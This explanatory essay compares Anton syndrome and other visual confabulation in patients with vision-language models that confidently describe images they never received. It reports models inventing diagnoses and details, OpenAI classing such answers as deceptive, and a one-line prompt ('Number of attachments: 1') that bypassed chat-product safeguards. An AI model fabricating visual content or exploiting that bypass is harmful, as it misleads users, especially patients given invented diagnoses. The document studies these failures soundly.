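# Visual confabulation in people and ungrounded visual claims in multimodal models

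## Visual confabulation, reality monitoring and how a vision-language model reads an image

Visual confabulation is a sincere but false report of seeing something. It occurs in some people with brain damage, and multimodal AI models, which take in images as well as text, produce statements that closely resemble it. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who had lost most of his sight after a brain haemorrhage. When his examiners held up a pair of scissors, he reported seeing a white coat. Another time, he misnamed a watch and, when corrected, insisted he had named it correctly.

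In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose a photograph of someone's skin, but attached no photograph. The model often gave a diagnosis anyway, and melanoma was among the common ones.

Both reports are confident, but neither is based on anything seen. Whether the similarity goes further depends on what went wrong in each case, and clinicians have separate terms for several of the possible failures.

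### The clinical terms and how they come apart

Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own neurological deficit. The neurologist Joseph Babinski described it in 1914 in people with paralysis on one side of the body. Anton syndrome is its most extreme visual form. Patients are totally blind, usually from damage to both occipital lobes at the back of the brain, but are unaware of it, and some cover the blindness with confabulation. *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia* (Barojas-Alvarez, Longoria-Ibarrola and colleagues, 2021) describes a 39-year-old man, JC, who could not tell light from dark. He tripped over his furniture, told his wife that the house was a mess, and kept asking for the keys to his truck. Most people blinded by occipital damage know that they are blind, so the loss of vision alone cannot explain JC's behaviour.

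*Perceptual Disturbances and Disorders in the ICD-11* (Langguth, Landgrebe and De Ridder, 2025) gives the World Health Organization's definition of a hallucination as a sensory perception without the appropriate external stimulus, whether or not the person realises that the perception is unreal. It defines an illusion as a misinterpretation of something really sensed, such as a figure made out in shadows. In practice there is no sharp line between the two, as *Visual Hallucinations in the Psychosis Spectrum* points out. Confabulation differs from hallucination because it is a report, and there may be no experience behind it. A hallucination is an experience, even if the person never mentions it.

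Hallucination can occur without anosognosia, as in Charles Bonnet syndrome. People with the syndrome have lost some or all of their sight and hallucinate, but they typically know that they are hallucinating. *Beyond Hyperexcitability* (Altieri and Battaglini, 2026) retells the first recorded case, that of Charles Lullin, an 89-year-old Swiss magistrate who began to see men, women, birds and buildings after cataract surgery and understood that his mind had made them. Up to 60% of patients are confused at first, particularly when the hallucination suits its surroundings, which suggests that some of them have to work out that the visions are unreal.

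Patients can also deny a visual deficit without describing anything they claim to see. *When visual metacognition fails* (Michel, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a blind patient who could not say how many fingers his doctor was holding up. When the doctor reminded him that he had claimed to see well, he raised his voice and said, "I can see well!!!", but described nothing. Milder cases are common among people with hemianopia, the loss of half the visual field. Many do not notice the loss, few confabulate about it, and they often accept it once a formal test has demonstrated it.

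Inventing visual content and failing to notice a loss of vision are separate faults, although one patient may have both. *Facial blindsight* (Solcà, Guggisberg and colleagues, 2015) reports on a patient, A.M., who was totally blind at first and denied any trouble with his sight. He described a person he could hear in the room as wearing red clothes and a green hat. His description alone doesn't show whether he had a vivid mental image that he mistook for sight, or had no image and said what seemed likely.

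The first of these possibilities would be a failure of reality monitoring, the capacity to distinguish what came from outside from what was generated within. Reality monitoring is part of source monitoring, the wider capacity to work out where information came from, such as sight, memory, imagination or another speaker. A person who remembers hearing a bit of trivia from a friend, but actually read it in the newspaper, has made a source-monitoring error. Reality monitoring is called perceptual reality monitoring when it applies to a present experience rather than a memory. All of these are forms of metacognition, the monitoring and judging of one's own mental states or outputs. Michel and colleagues suggest that a fault in reality monitoring may distinguish the Anton patients who describe elaborate scenes from people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who recognize that their hallucinations aren't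 real.

Definitions differ on whether a confabulation has to be false, and many clinical ones require it. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, prefers to define confabulation by its poor grounding. On this account, people confabulate when they tell a story that they believe is true but that the relevant evidence does not support, even if the story happens to be true. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, rejects even this criterion, at least for memory, and defines a confabulation as a seeming memory that does not depend in the proper way on any past representation of the event. On this view, someone who has lost access to the facts of his own life but happens to give his correct age is still confabulating.

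An examiner at the bedside can recognise a report as confabulated only when it is false, so there is good reason to keep falsity in the definition of visual confabulation. With a model, an examiner can remove the image and ask again, which comes close to testing the dependence Bernecker has in mind, so a wider category is useful for models. An ungrounded claim is a statement about an image that the image given to the model did not support or did not cause, whether or not the statement is true.

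### From image to words

A vision-language model is a language model that also receives images, converted into vectors (lists of numbers) that it processes alongside words. According to *LRCP* (2026), most current large vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. These models process an image in four steps.

1. The system cuts the image into small patches, and the encoder turns each patch into a vector. LLaVA, an early open model which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, uses 576 patches, as *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) explains.
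2. The projector converts each patch vector into the format that the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA this took a single matrix multiplication. The resulting vectors are the image tokens.
3. The image tokens join the vectors for the words of the question in one sequence, and the whole sequence passes through the language model's layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention lets one position draw on others, so the words of the question can take up information from the patches.
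4. After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The system picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation.

If V stands for the image tokens, T for the text of the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the successive words of the answer Y, the probability of the answer is a product over its words:

p(Y | V, T) = ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | V, T, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

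The parts can differ greatly in size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined an encoder with about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion. They trained only the projector connecting the two, which has 50 million parameters.

Two features of this design are relevant to ungrounded claims. First, the formula still works when V is empty. The model then calculates the next word from the text alone, and nothing in the calculation stops it or flags the missing image. Second, the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that developers score the model during training on the text it produces and leave out the image tokens. An answer guessed from the question therefore gets the same score as the same answer read from the image. Asadi and colleagues suspect that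 this is how models come to describe absent images, but they have not tested the idea by changing the training.

A model's language prior is what it can predict in this way from text and training alone, before it uses the image. People have similar prior expectations. Michel and colleagues cite a man who had lost his colour vision and was asked whether he found it hard to eat colourless food. He said no, because you just know what colour your food is, and spinach is green.

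Lee and colleagues measured the prior of GLM-5.2 with an image-removal contrast, asking it the same questions with and without the images. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions about pictures, random guessing would score 12.2%. The model scored 42.3% without the images and 56.8% with them. On the related MMMU test, images raised its score on accounting questions from 36.7% to 56.7%, because the pictures contained figures that were not in the questions. On art questions, it scored 63.3% without images and 56.7% with them.

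Such an average shows how much the images helped over a whole test, but it is less reliable for judging any single answer. When the text and the picture both support the same answer, removing the picture leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model used it.

### Hidden states, and what a probe can show

Researchers examine a model's hidden states to find out how it processed an image before answering. A hidden state is the vector of numbers a model holds at one layer and one token position. GLM-5.2 has 78 layers, so an image of 576 tokens would produce about 45,000 hidden states, not counting those for the text.

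A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from these vectors. The researcher collects hidden states from many examples in which the property is known, trains the classifier on some of them, and tests it on the rest. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish patches showing an object from those showing background. Using only the projector's output, it scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using hidden states from later layers raised the score by at most 0.03. The information that an object was present, and where, was therefore already in the language model's input.

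What researchers find in a model's hidden states depends partly on the method they use to read them. Some methods, called lenses, need no training and match a hidden state to the words it most resembles. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compared three lenses on 15 models. Their own, which matches image tokens to words as they occur in sentences, gave an interpretable description for 68% of the tokens. Two older lenses, which match the tokens to isolated vocabulary items, did so for 32% and 24%. So when a method finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form the method cannot read.

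A model does not necessarily use a property that a probe can read from it. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) cites earlier work on "seeing but not believing", in which a model registers the relevant visual cue internally but does not make full use of it in its decision. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) also cites evidence that models underuse what their encoders capture and fall back on language priors. To show that a model uses a property, a researcher has to intervene in the model's processing. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) does this by adding random noise to the model's components and hidden states to measure what each contributes.

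Test scores also cannot establish whether a model received useful information from an image. Lee and colleagues found that a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, scored 41.0% with the images on a task about which of two surfaces is darker, roughly what it would score from the text alone. They interpret this as the model receiving the visual information and its prior then overriding it. That may be so, but a model that had received no useful visual information would have scored about the same.

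Probes for ungrounded claims also need labelled training examples. *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels the answer a model gives when it has the image by comparing it with the answer the model gives when the image is missing. The paper treats this label as a behavioural proxy because no one can directly observe whether an answer came from the image. A probe trained on such labels may therefore detect answers that would have been the same without the image, even if the model used the image to produce them.

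### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"

Most AI researchers call a model's confident errors hallucinations. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (*PLOS Digital Health*, 2023), Smith, Greaves and Panch object that hallucinations are sensory experiences, which language models do not have. They propose "confabulation", which refers to incorrect details that the speaker does not recognise as incorrect, and does not imply consciousness. They concede that the word is less familiar and less evocative.

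Smith and colleagues' argument against "hallucination" is sound with respect to the word's clinical meaning. It also applies to models that accept images, since receiving an image as vectors does not show that a model experiences anything. Their case for "confabulation" is weaker. It rests partly on neuroanatomy, comparing language models to a left hemisphere that has lost the restraint of the right. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, which compares model errors with human psychopathology, finds the similarity mainly in observable behaviour, in how both fill gaps and strive for coherence, and regards the mechanisms as fundamentally different. "Confabulation" therefore avoids the unsupported implication that models have experiences, but risks implying, also without support, that their errors have the same mechanism as human confabulation.

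"Confabulation" has also acquired incompatible technical meanings. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) keep "hallucination" as the general term for a confident wrong answer to a text question. They classify these errors by asking the question again without adding information, varying the phrasing, the instructions and the settings that control how the model selects words. If any version produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from the trick question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" although they know the ark was Noah's. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation. If no version produces the right answer but at least one produces an admission of uncertainty, they do not count the error as a hallucination.

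The *Nature* paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as a wrong and arbitrary answer, meaning one that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues would call that error a semantic illusion, because asking again can recover the right answer. They use "confabulation" for an error that persists when the question is repeated, which the *Nature* definition excludes.

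The distinction Kim and colleagues draw has practical value. They re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the reduction methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Part of this difference follows from defining semantic illusions as errors that some rewording can fix. The more informative result is that confabulations remained the hardest errors to correct even when the model received outside knowledge.

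However, all of these definitions assume the answer is wrong, and a model can correctly describe an image it never received. It is therefore safer to use "ungrounded claim" for models and keep "visual confabulation" for people.

### When a model failure counts as a counterpart

Calling a model's failure the counterpart of a human one is a stronger claim than saying the two look alike, and it should meet three tests.

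The behaviour must be alike, but this is the easiest test to pass and the least informative. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model on questions about chest X-rays with the images removed, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The model has no image encoder, so the wording of an answer is weak evidence of where the fault is.

The failure must also occur at the same functional stage. According to Michel and colleagues, a person notices a loss of vision by forming an expectation of normal sight, comparing it with incoming visual information, and drawing a conclusion from the mismatch, and a failure at any of these steps can lead to anosognosia. A model would meet this criterion only if it had a step with a comparable function and that step failed. A model that never had such a step has a different condition from a patient who lost one,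 and probably needs a different remedy.

Finally, the same kind of intervention must change it. Two interventions are of the same kind if they do the same thing, such as restoring some of the input or presenting evidence of error. In several cases of Anton syndrome, patients became aware of their blindness just as some vision returned. A model would match that pattern if it confidently described absent images but reported the problem when it received a badly degraded one. If it were equally confident about both, it would differ from those patients in this respect.

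None of the three tests requires a model to have experiences. They concern reports, processing steps and the effects of interventions, which researchers can examine without deciding whether it does. Passing all three would not settle that question.

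## Noticing that visual input is missing

Strokes on both sides of the brain destroyed nearly all of one woman's primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. She was completely blind but denied it. In *Imagery without perception*, Goldenberg and colleagues (1995) could often trace what she claimed to see to something she had just heard or touched and had apparently turned into a mental picture. In an exchange retold by Michel and colleagues, an examiner held a comb in front of her, and she described a small exercise book. When the examiner asked whether the exercise book might be coming from her memory, she replied, "I do see that there is an exercise book."

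A mental picture could explain why she described an exercise book, but not why she failed to notice that she was receiving nothing from her eyes. People can fail to notice missing visual input without imagining anything. Models that describe images they were not given also fail to detect, or at least to report, that visual input is missing.

Some patients who deny their blindness act as if they had partly noticed it. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman, blind after strokes in both occipital lobes, who quickly gave a wrong answer when asked about the doctor's tie. She denied any loss of sight, yet she felt for the utensils on her meal tray and accepted help with eating. Towards the end of her stay, she asked a nurse to light some candles because the room seemed dark. Seneca recorded a similar complaint from a blind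 woman called Harpaste, who kept asking to move because her apartments were too dark. Both women noticed that something was wrong with what they saw, but attributed it to the lighting.

### How often people miss a loss of sight

Anton syndrome is rare, and its prevalence is hard to estimate, but unawareness of a partial loss of vision is common. In the studies of hemianopia that Michel and colleagues collect, the share of patients who did not know they were blind in half the visual field ranges from 19% to 88%. Some of this spread may be due to how soon patients were tested after their strokes. The study with the lowest figure tested them within a week, while one that tested them within 24 hours found that 62% were unaware.

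How researchers define unawareness probably matters too. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss*, a systematic review, cites a study of 479 patients with visual field loss, 16% of whom did not complain of it. Patients may know about the loss without complaining of it, and those who admit to it under questioning may only just have worked it out. The figures are good evidence that, soon after a stroke, many people don't notice they have lost half their visual field, but they don't establish a rate.

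People without brain damage can also fail to notice that visual input is missing. Age-related macular degeneration destroys the centre of the retina, and in a study of 153 people with the disease, 56% were unaware of their blind areas with both eyes open. These areas were up to 30 degrees across. Other studies found rates from 84% to 98%. Michel and colleagues mention that only half of people with open-angle glaucoma know they have it, but this is weaker evidence because people with early glaucoma may have little vision loss to notice.

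### Expectation, comparison and belief

According to Michel and colleagues, people have to infer that they have lost vision, because having the loss is not enough to make them aware of it. In their account, the brain first forms an expectation of what normal sight would deliver. It then compares this expectation with the signals that arrive, and a mismatch produces an error signal. Finally, the error signal reaches the metacognitive system, which revises the person's belief about how well they can see.

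The expectation can fail to form because the brain may need the same areas for seeing as for imagining or remembering sight. A patient asked whether anything is wrong with her sight may try to recall how things looked before her stroke. If the stroke damaged the areas she needs for this, what she recalls may be no richer than what she sees now, so she finds no difference. Slow diseases can have the same result without damaging the brain. Glaucoma, for example, develops over 10 to 15 years, so expectations have time to adjust to each small loss.

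The comparison can fail when internally generated content replaces the missing input, as preserved imagery may have done for the woman with the comb. Her brain would then have compared its expectation with its own imagery and found a good match. A milder version happens in everyone. The visual system fills in each eye's natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the retina, so people don't notice it.

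The last step, revising the belief, can fail even when an error signal arrives. Damage to the metacognitive system could prevent the revision, or the system might have been poor at such revisions all along. Michel and colleagues cite a study in which people unaware of their hemianopia were also overconfident about their answers to riddles, compared with people who were aware of it. They also point to a handful of patients who denied their blindness, which came from damage to the visual pathway before it reaches the visual cortex. These patients also had prefrontal damage, which could have impaired their metacognition, but Michel and colleagues concede that such cases are very rare and hard to interpret.

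They summarize this as "no news is good news". The metacognitive system assumes that vision is working until an error signal arrives, so a person who gets no error signal after a stroke still believes they can see. A system that instead treated a lack of confirmation as a sign of failure would detect blindness even if the lesion had destroyed the means of producing an error signal.

The account covers a wide range of cases because it allows for failure in several places. This also makes it hard to refute, since almost any unaware patient will fit one failure or another. It needs to explain particular cases better than competing accounts do, and to predict something they do not.

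### Rival accounts and the lesion evidence

Gabriel Anton, for whom the syndrome is named, thought that damage disconnected the visual areas from those responsible for speech. As Maddula and colleagues summarise this view, the speech areas receive no input and produce an invented response. This would explain the patients' false answers. But if only the speech areas lacked the information, patients should be able to show in other ways that they know they are blind, and Michel and colleagues object that they do not. Maddula's patient is a partial exception, since she felt for her utensils while denying that she needed to. But people can adapt their behaviour without explicitly believing that they have a deficit, so her case does not answer the objection.

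Another old proposal is that patients deny their blindness because they cannot bear the truth. Michel and colleagues reply that people with hemianopia or eye disease generally accept their vision loss once they have objective proof. This is a good argument against motivated denial as a general explanation, but it is weaker when applied to Anton syndrome, in which some patients reject the proof. *The neurological implications of metacognition* describes a compromise in which the comparison fails and emotional factors may influence that failure.

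Neglect, the failure to attend to one side of space, often accompanies unawareness of a deficit, but the two can occur separately. Neglect of one side also cannot explain why somebody fails to notice losing colour vision or the centre of the visual field. Forgetting what normal sight was like, or forgetting a test they just failed, might explain some patients' unawareness, but many people who are unaware of hemianopia have no memory impairment. Most people with Anton syndrome also eventually learn that they are blind and do not go back to denying it, which would be difficult with a lasting memory impairment.

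Brain lesions can help compare these explanations. In *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, Kletenik, Gaudet and colleagues (2023) analysed 267 lesions that had caused either vision loss or weakness, in patients who were aware of the deficit and patients who were not. Lesions that cause anosognosia occur in many different places, so the researchers used brain scans of 1,000 healthy people to find what each damaged location normally connects to, meaning the regions whose activity rises and falls with activity there. Lesions that caused unawareness of vision loss were connected to the visual association cortex, which processes signals from the primary visual cortex, and to the posterior cingulate. Unawareness of either deficit was associated with connections to the hippocampus and the precuneus, which both have a role in memory. Kletenik told Medical Xpress (2023)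 that people need memory structures to compare what they see with stored information and to keep track of how their abilities have changed.

Pini, Bisio and colleagues (2023), a group in Padua, reached a different result in *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex*. They found that Anton syndrome depends on damage to both the primary visual cortex and the visual areas beyond it, together with the disconnection of frontal and parietal regions that control attention. A conference abstract of the same work, *Visual and Motor Anosognosia* by Monai, Palacino and colleagues, reports that the group compared 16 Anton lesions from published cases with lesions from 16 people with hemianopia. The group copied each control's one-sided lesion onto the other side of the brain to simulate damage to both sides.

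Both groups implicate visual areas beyond the primary visual cortex, but one finds a memory network and the other an attention network. Neither result is strong enough to exclude the other. Both groups inferred disconnection from the brains of healthy people, and the Padua controls were not blind, so nobody could have checked whether people with those simulated lesions would know they were blind. The three-step account would predict damage to the higher visual areas if patients cannot form an expectation of normal sight. The memory network is compatible with the same failure, but also with a failure to store the result of the comparison, and Michel and colleagues, including Kletenik, suggest that it could reflect faulty reality monitoring. The lesion maps narrow down which systems are involved but do not identify which step fails.

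### Why a partial loss may be easier to notice

The three-step account predicts, counterintuitively, that people should notice a partial loss of vision more easily than a complete one. The brain needs two things to produce an error signal: enough working visual system to generate an expectation, and some remaining input that conflicts with it. Complete destruction of the visual system can remove both.

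Several recoveries fit this prediction. The man who had lost his colour vision but knew that spinach is green described coloured objects as greyish. When a test showed him the problem, he was astonished and blamed poor lighting. He became aware of the deficit as his colour vision returned over two months. Ferreira and colleagues' stroke patient, who had reported seeing a white coat when shown scissors, acknowledged about a month after admission that his vision was reduced. By then he could recognise objects held close to his face. Maddula's patient asked for candles, and her doctors suspected that she had by then regained some perception of light.

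But other things besides vision improve after a stroke. Ferreira and colleagues could not rule out that delirium had affected their patient's early answers, and a patient who keeps bumping into furniture for a month gathers evidence that something is wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare patients at the same interval after their strokes, some with returning sight and some without, which single case reports cannot do.

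*The "Altitudinal Anton's Syndrome"* (Carota, Bianchini and colleagues, 2013) describes a direct counterexample, a 69-year-old man who was blind only in the upper half of his visual field and insisted that nothing was wrong with his sight. A stimulus in the blind area sped up his reaction to an identical one below, which shows that he still processed some information from the blind area. He was also inattentive to his left side, and the paper suggests that damage to the right hemisphere may be necessary for such denial.

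The prediction is easier to defend if it concerns how much function survives in the affected part of the visual system rather than how much of the visual field is lost. Hemianopia has high rates of unawareness, which looks like another counterexample because the loss of vision is only partial. But the loss can be complete within the blind half. The revised prediction therefore explains why many people overlook a missing half-field yet become aware of a deficit as degraded vision returns.

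### Models asked about images they never received

To measure how often models detect a missing image, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that do not exist. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, ranging from chest X-rays and brain scans to birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting. A typical question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The researchers sent each question with no image and no other instructions, then used GPT-5 to check whether the response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. If it did neither, they counted it as a mirage response, meaning an answer that describes visual content without any sign of doubt when no image was supplied.

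The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave mirage responses more than 60% of the time on average. Their responses were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asked to name the object in an astronomical photograph, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon.

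Mirage responses became more common when the researchers told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence in the data. Most models then gave such responses 90% to 100% of the time. Developers commonly use this kind of instruction because it improves accuracy when there is an image. The companies' chat products acknowledged the missing image more often than the same models did through the programming interface, which suggests that the products have added safeguards. Writing "Number of attachments: 1" in the message was enough to bypass these safeguards.

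These rates are approximate because GPT-5, the judge, checked whether a response admitted that the image was missing or expressed doubt, but not whether it described anything. A response that refused to give medical advice without mentioning the image could therefore count as a mirage. Such responses are unlikely to account for most of the 60%, since the published examples contain many invented details.

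Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of absent medical image, including the skin photograph, 200 times each. A normal result was among the most frequent answers, but the model diagnosed disease far more often, including heart attacks and cancers that would need urgent treatment. Each prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, as might happen if an upload failed after the software had recorded the attachment. The experiment therefore does not show how often the model would diagnose disease if nobody had told it that an image was there.

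Miah (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, later found comparable rates when visual input was present but useless. The 14 models, tested on 19,004 samples, answered confidently without relevant visual evidence in 57.3% to 75.0% of cases, depending on the model.

### Right answers without the image

A mirage response can be correct, and on standard tests it often is. Asadi and colleagues ran four models through six tests of visual understanding, once with the images and once without. They divided the score without images by the score with them and called the result the mirage score:

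mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

The models averaged 70% to 80%. Individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests at the upper end. For every model on every test, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them.

These figures overstate the models' knowledge because the mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. One of the tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 80% on such a test with images and guessed at random without them would get about 50% without images, for a mirage score of 62.5%. That 50% would exceed the 30 points that the images added. Guessing explains less of the results on questions with more options. Random guessing would score about 20% on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with five options per question. GPT-5.1 answered 877 of the 2,000 questions correctly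 without the images, or 44%, compared with 65.5% with them.

The model was using something in the text. It drew partly on legitimate medical knowledge, since a patient's age and symptoms make some diagnoses more likely. It probably also drew on familiarity with the tests. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two of them when the prompt merely mentioned the test's name.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from a large test called ReXVQA. On new questions from the same test, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the test, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers, though training on questions by the same makers gave it an advantage. Its success is evidence that the test's questions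 give away their answers, but it is little evidence of how the larger models reach theirs.

The researchers devised a filter called B-Clean to compare models more fairly. They run every model without images, discard each question that any model answers correctly, and then test the models with images on the remaining questions. The filter removed about three quarters of the questions in the three tests they tried.

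| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | 428 of 1,730 | 514 of 2,000 | 240 of 1,042 |
| GPT-5.1, before and after | 76.0%, 67.1% | 65.5%, 41.1% | 61.5%, 15.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, before and after | 81.0%, 72.8% | 77.8%, 52.3% | 68.8%, 23.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | 68.0%, 68.2% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 63.5%, 22.1% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places on two of the three tests, so the original rankings partly reflected skill at answering without images. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the lower scores as absolute measures. The filter keeps only questions that every candidate model got wrong without the image, so a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero, well below random guessing. Questions that nobody can guess are also likely to be harder. The fall on MicroVQA, a test about microscope images,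 is consistent with models relying heavily on the text, but it does not directly measure how much they use the images.

In the last experiment, which is the most relevant to noticing, Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 three of the tests without images. In one condition, they added a sentence explaining that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Adding this sentence lowered accuracy on all three tests. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, the model did worse with the explanation in 23, better in 5 and the same in 2. The researchers suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told the image is missing, but otherwise behaves as if an image existed and picks up hidden patterns that its cautious reasoning does not use.

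The test covered only one model, GPT-5.1, and did not examine its internals. The added sentence also required the model to write out its reason for choosing an answer, which could itself have changed its performance. Still, the result shows that a statement about the missing image changes how the model answers, so the absence alone had not already produced the same change.

### What developers have found

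OpenAI ran its own missing-image test before Asadi and colleagues published theirs. The GPT-5 system card, a safety report OpenAI released with the model in August 2025, describes removing all the images from CharXiv, a test about scientific charts. OpenAI classed 87% of the responses from its earlier model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% of those from the reasoning version of GPT-5.

That 9% is far below the average of more than 60% on Phantom-0, which also included GPT-5. One likely reason is that OpenAI removed important content, such as the image, from some of GPT-5's training requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. The missing-image test was therefore similar to something it had practised. The two tests also define failure differently, and one covers only charts while the other covers 20 categories of questions. Asadi and colleagues tested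 GPT-5 both with and without extended reasoning. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

Later versions had higher failure rates. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied GPT-5.2 that December, reports results for prompts with strict rules about the form of the answer, such as an instruction to output only an integer, and for prompts with lenient rules. GPT-5.1 failed about 34% of the time on both, while GPT-5.2 failed 88.8% of the time under strict rules and 54% under lenient ones. OpenAI attributes the increase partly to GPT-5.2 following instructions more closely, since a model that outputs only an integer cannot mention a missing image. This doesn't explain the whole increase, because GPT-5.2 still failed about 20 percentage points more often than GPT-5.1 when the rules left room for an explanation. These rates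 are not strictly comparable with GPT-5's 9%, because OpenAI now counted any attempt at an answer as a failure.

These figures are for models from 2025. OpenAI has released several models since, and in 2026 it included deception tests from the original GPT-5 card in its evaluations of GPT-5.4 Thinking. More recent evidence from outside the company covers a mix of models. In October 2026, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reported mirage rates of 45% to 88% across ten base models given either a blank image or an image of the right kind but the wrong subject. The failure evidently persisted in vision-language models in general, but these results do not establish how often it occurs in the newest commercial ones.

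### Where the model's failure occurs

A patient with Anton syndrome has lost the signals that would let her notice she is blind. A multimodal model still has the comparable information, because its input sequence either contains image tokens or doesn't, and every later calculation could in principle depend on that difference. The three steps of Michel and colleagues offer a way to investigate why the absence of an image so often makes no difference to the model's answer.

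Models have expectations about what an image will contain, and the invented licence plates and diagnoses come from these. To notice that an image is missing, a model must also expect there to be one. A question about "this chest X-ray" gives it good grounds to do so, because the phrase refers to something the model should have received. Models also report missing images some of the time, and one model did so in most cases in OpenAI's chart test. At least for these models, a complete inability to expect an image is therefore unlikely to explain why they sometimes fail to notice a missing one.

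In an attention layer, each position divides its attention among the positions that exist, and the shares always add up to one. If the image tokens are missing, the words of the question attend more to each other. Later layers receive no empty slot where the image would have been, so the model has to learn to treat the absence of image tokens as information.

Something in the model's output does change when the image is absent. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, asked seven open models whether particular objects were present in a picture, and measured the difference between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers:

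Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

For objects that were in the picture, Δ was strongly positive when the models had the full image. Without the image, the models showed little preference in either direction. When the image was missing and "unknown" was offered as a third option, six of the seven models chose it 0% of the time, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time.

A model with only a weak preference between yes and no should answer "unknown", but these models rarely did. The loss of the image affected their output probabilities but not what they reported. This loosely resembles the case of the woman who felt for her utensils while denying that she was blind. *Mirage Probes* and related work address whether models' hidden states also hold a more explicit record of the missing image.

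In the experiment, GPT-5.1 answered differently when the prompt stated that the image was gone, which is roughly comparable to a person revising a belief. This is more like the people with hemianopia who accept a test result than the woman who insisted on her exercise book. However, her examiner challenged a claim she had already made, whereas GPT-5.1 was told that the image was missing before it answered. A fairer comparison would let the model describe the absent image first and then tell it that there was none.

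Lan and colleagues also tested something close to the partial-loss prediction. When heavy noise covered the picture, Gemma 3 12B chose "unknown" 78% of the time and Qwen3-VL 32B 81% of the time, but neither chose it when there was no picture. Recovering patients show the same pattern. Molmo showed it more weakly, choosing "unknown" 16% of the time under heavy noise. Three other models hardly used the option in either condition, and InternVL3-8B showed the reverse pattern. Gemma, Qwen3-VL 32B and Molmo also rarely chose "unknown" when a black mask covered three quarters of the picture. If surviving input made a loss noticeable, they should have chosen it often with the mask too. A simpler explanation is that these three models had learned from their training data to call noisy pictures unclear, but had learned nothing about missing ones.

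That points to a learned habit of answering, and evidence from training supports this. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* observes that ordinary training data contain no examples with absent or mismatched images, so training never corrects how a model handles them. The model answers as if it had worked out the image from the question. When the researchers trained only small additions to the language model, mirage rates fell to between 3% and 18%, and mirage responses to blank images disappeared. The language model could evidently learn to use information it was already receiving, with no change to the image encoder.

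OpenAI's results are consistent with this, although GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its training on missing images. A failure rate that rises by 20 points from one version to the next, and by another 35 when the prompt demands a fixed format, also looks more like a shift in the balance between competing habits than the loss of a component. A missing comparison is still possible, because training could lower the failure rate either by changing a habit or by creating a comparison that the model previously lacked. For now, a learned habit is the best-supported explanation of why models answer when an image is missing, but whether they first register that it is missing remains open.

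### Whether the question is to blame

A sceptic could say that the models never failed to notice that the image was missing. Asking what fracture is visible in an X-ray presupposes that there is an X-ray and that it shows a fracture. A cooperative model might go along with this, as it would if a user asked it to continue a story. The results give this view considerable support. Mirage rates rise when the prompt refers to visual evidence or to an attachment, and GPT-5.2 failed most often when its instructions allowed only an answer. The objection is strongest against the medical experiment, in which the prompt falsely stated that an image was attached.

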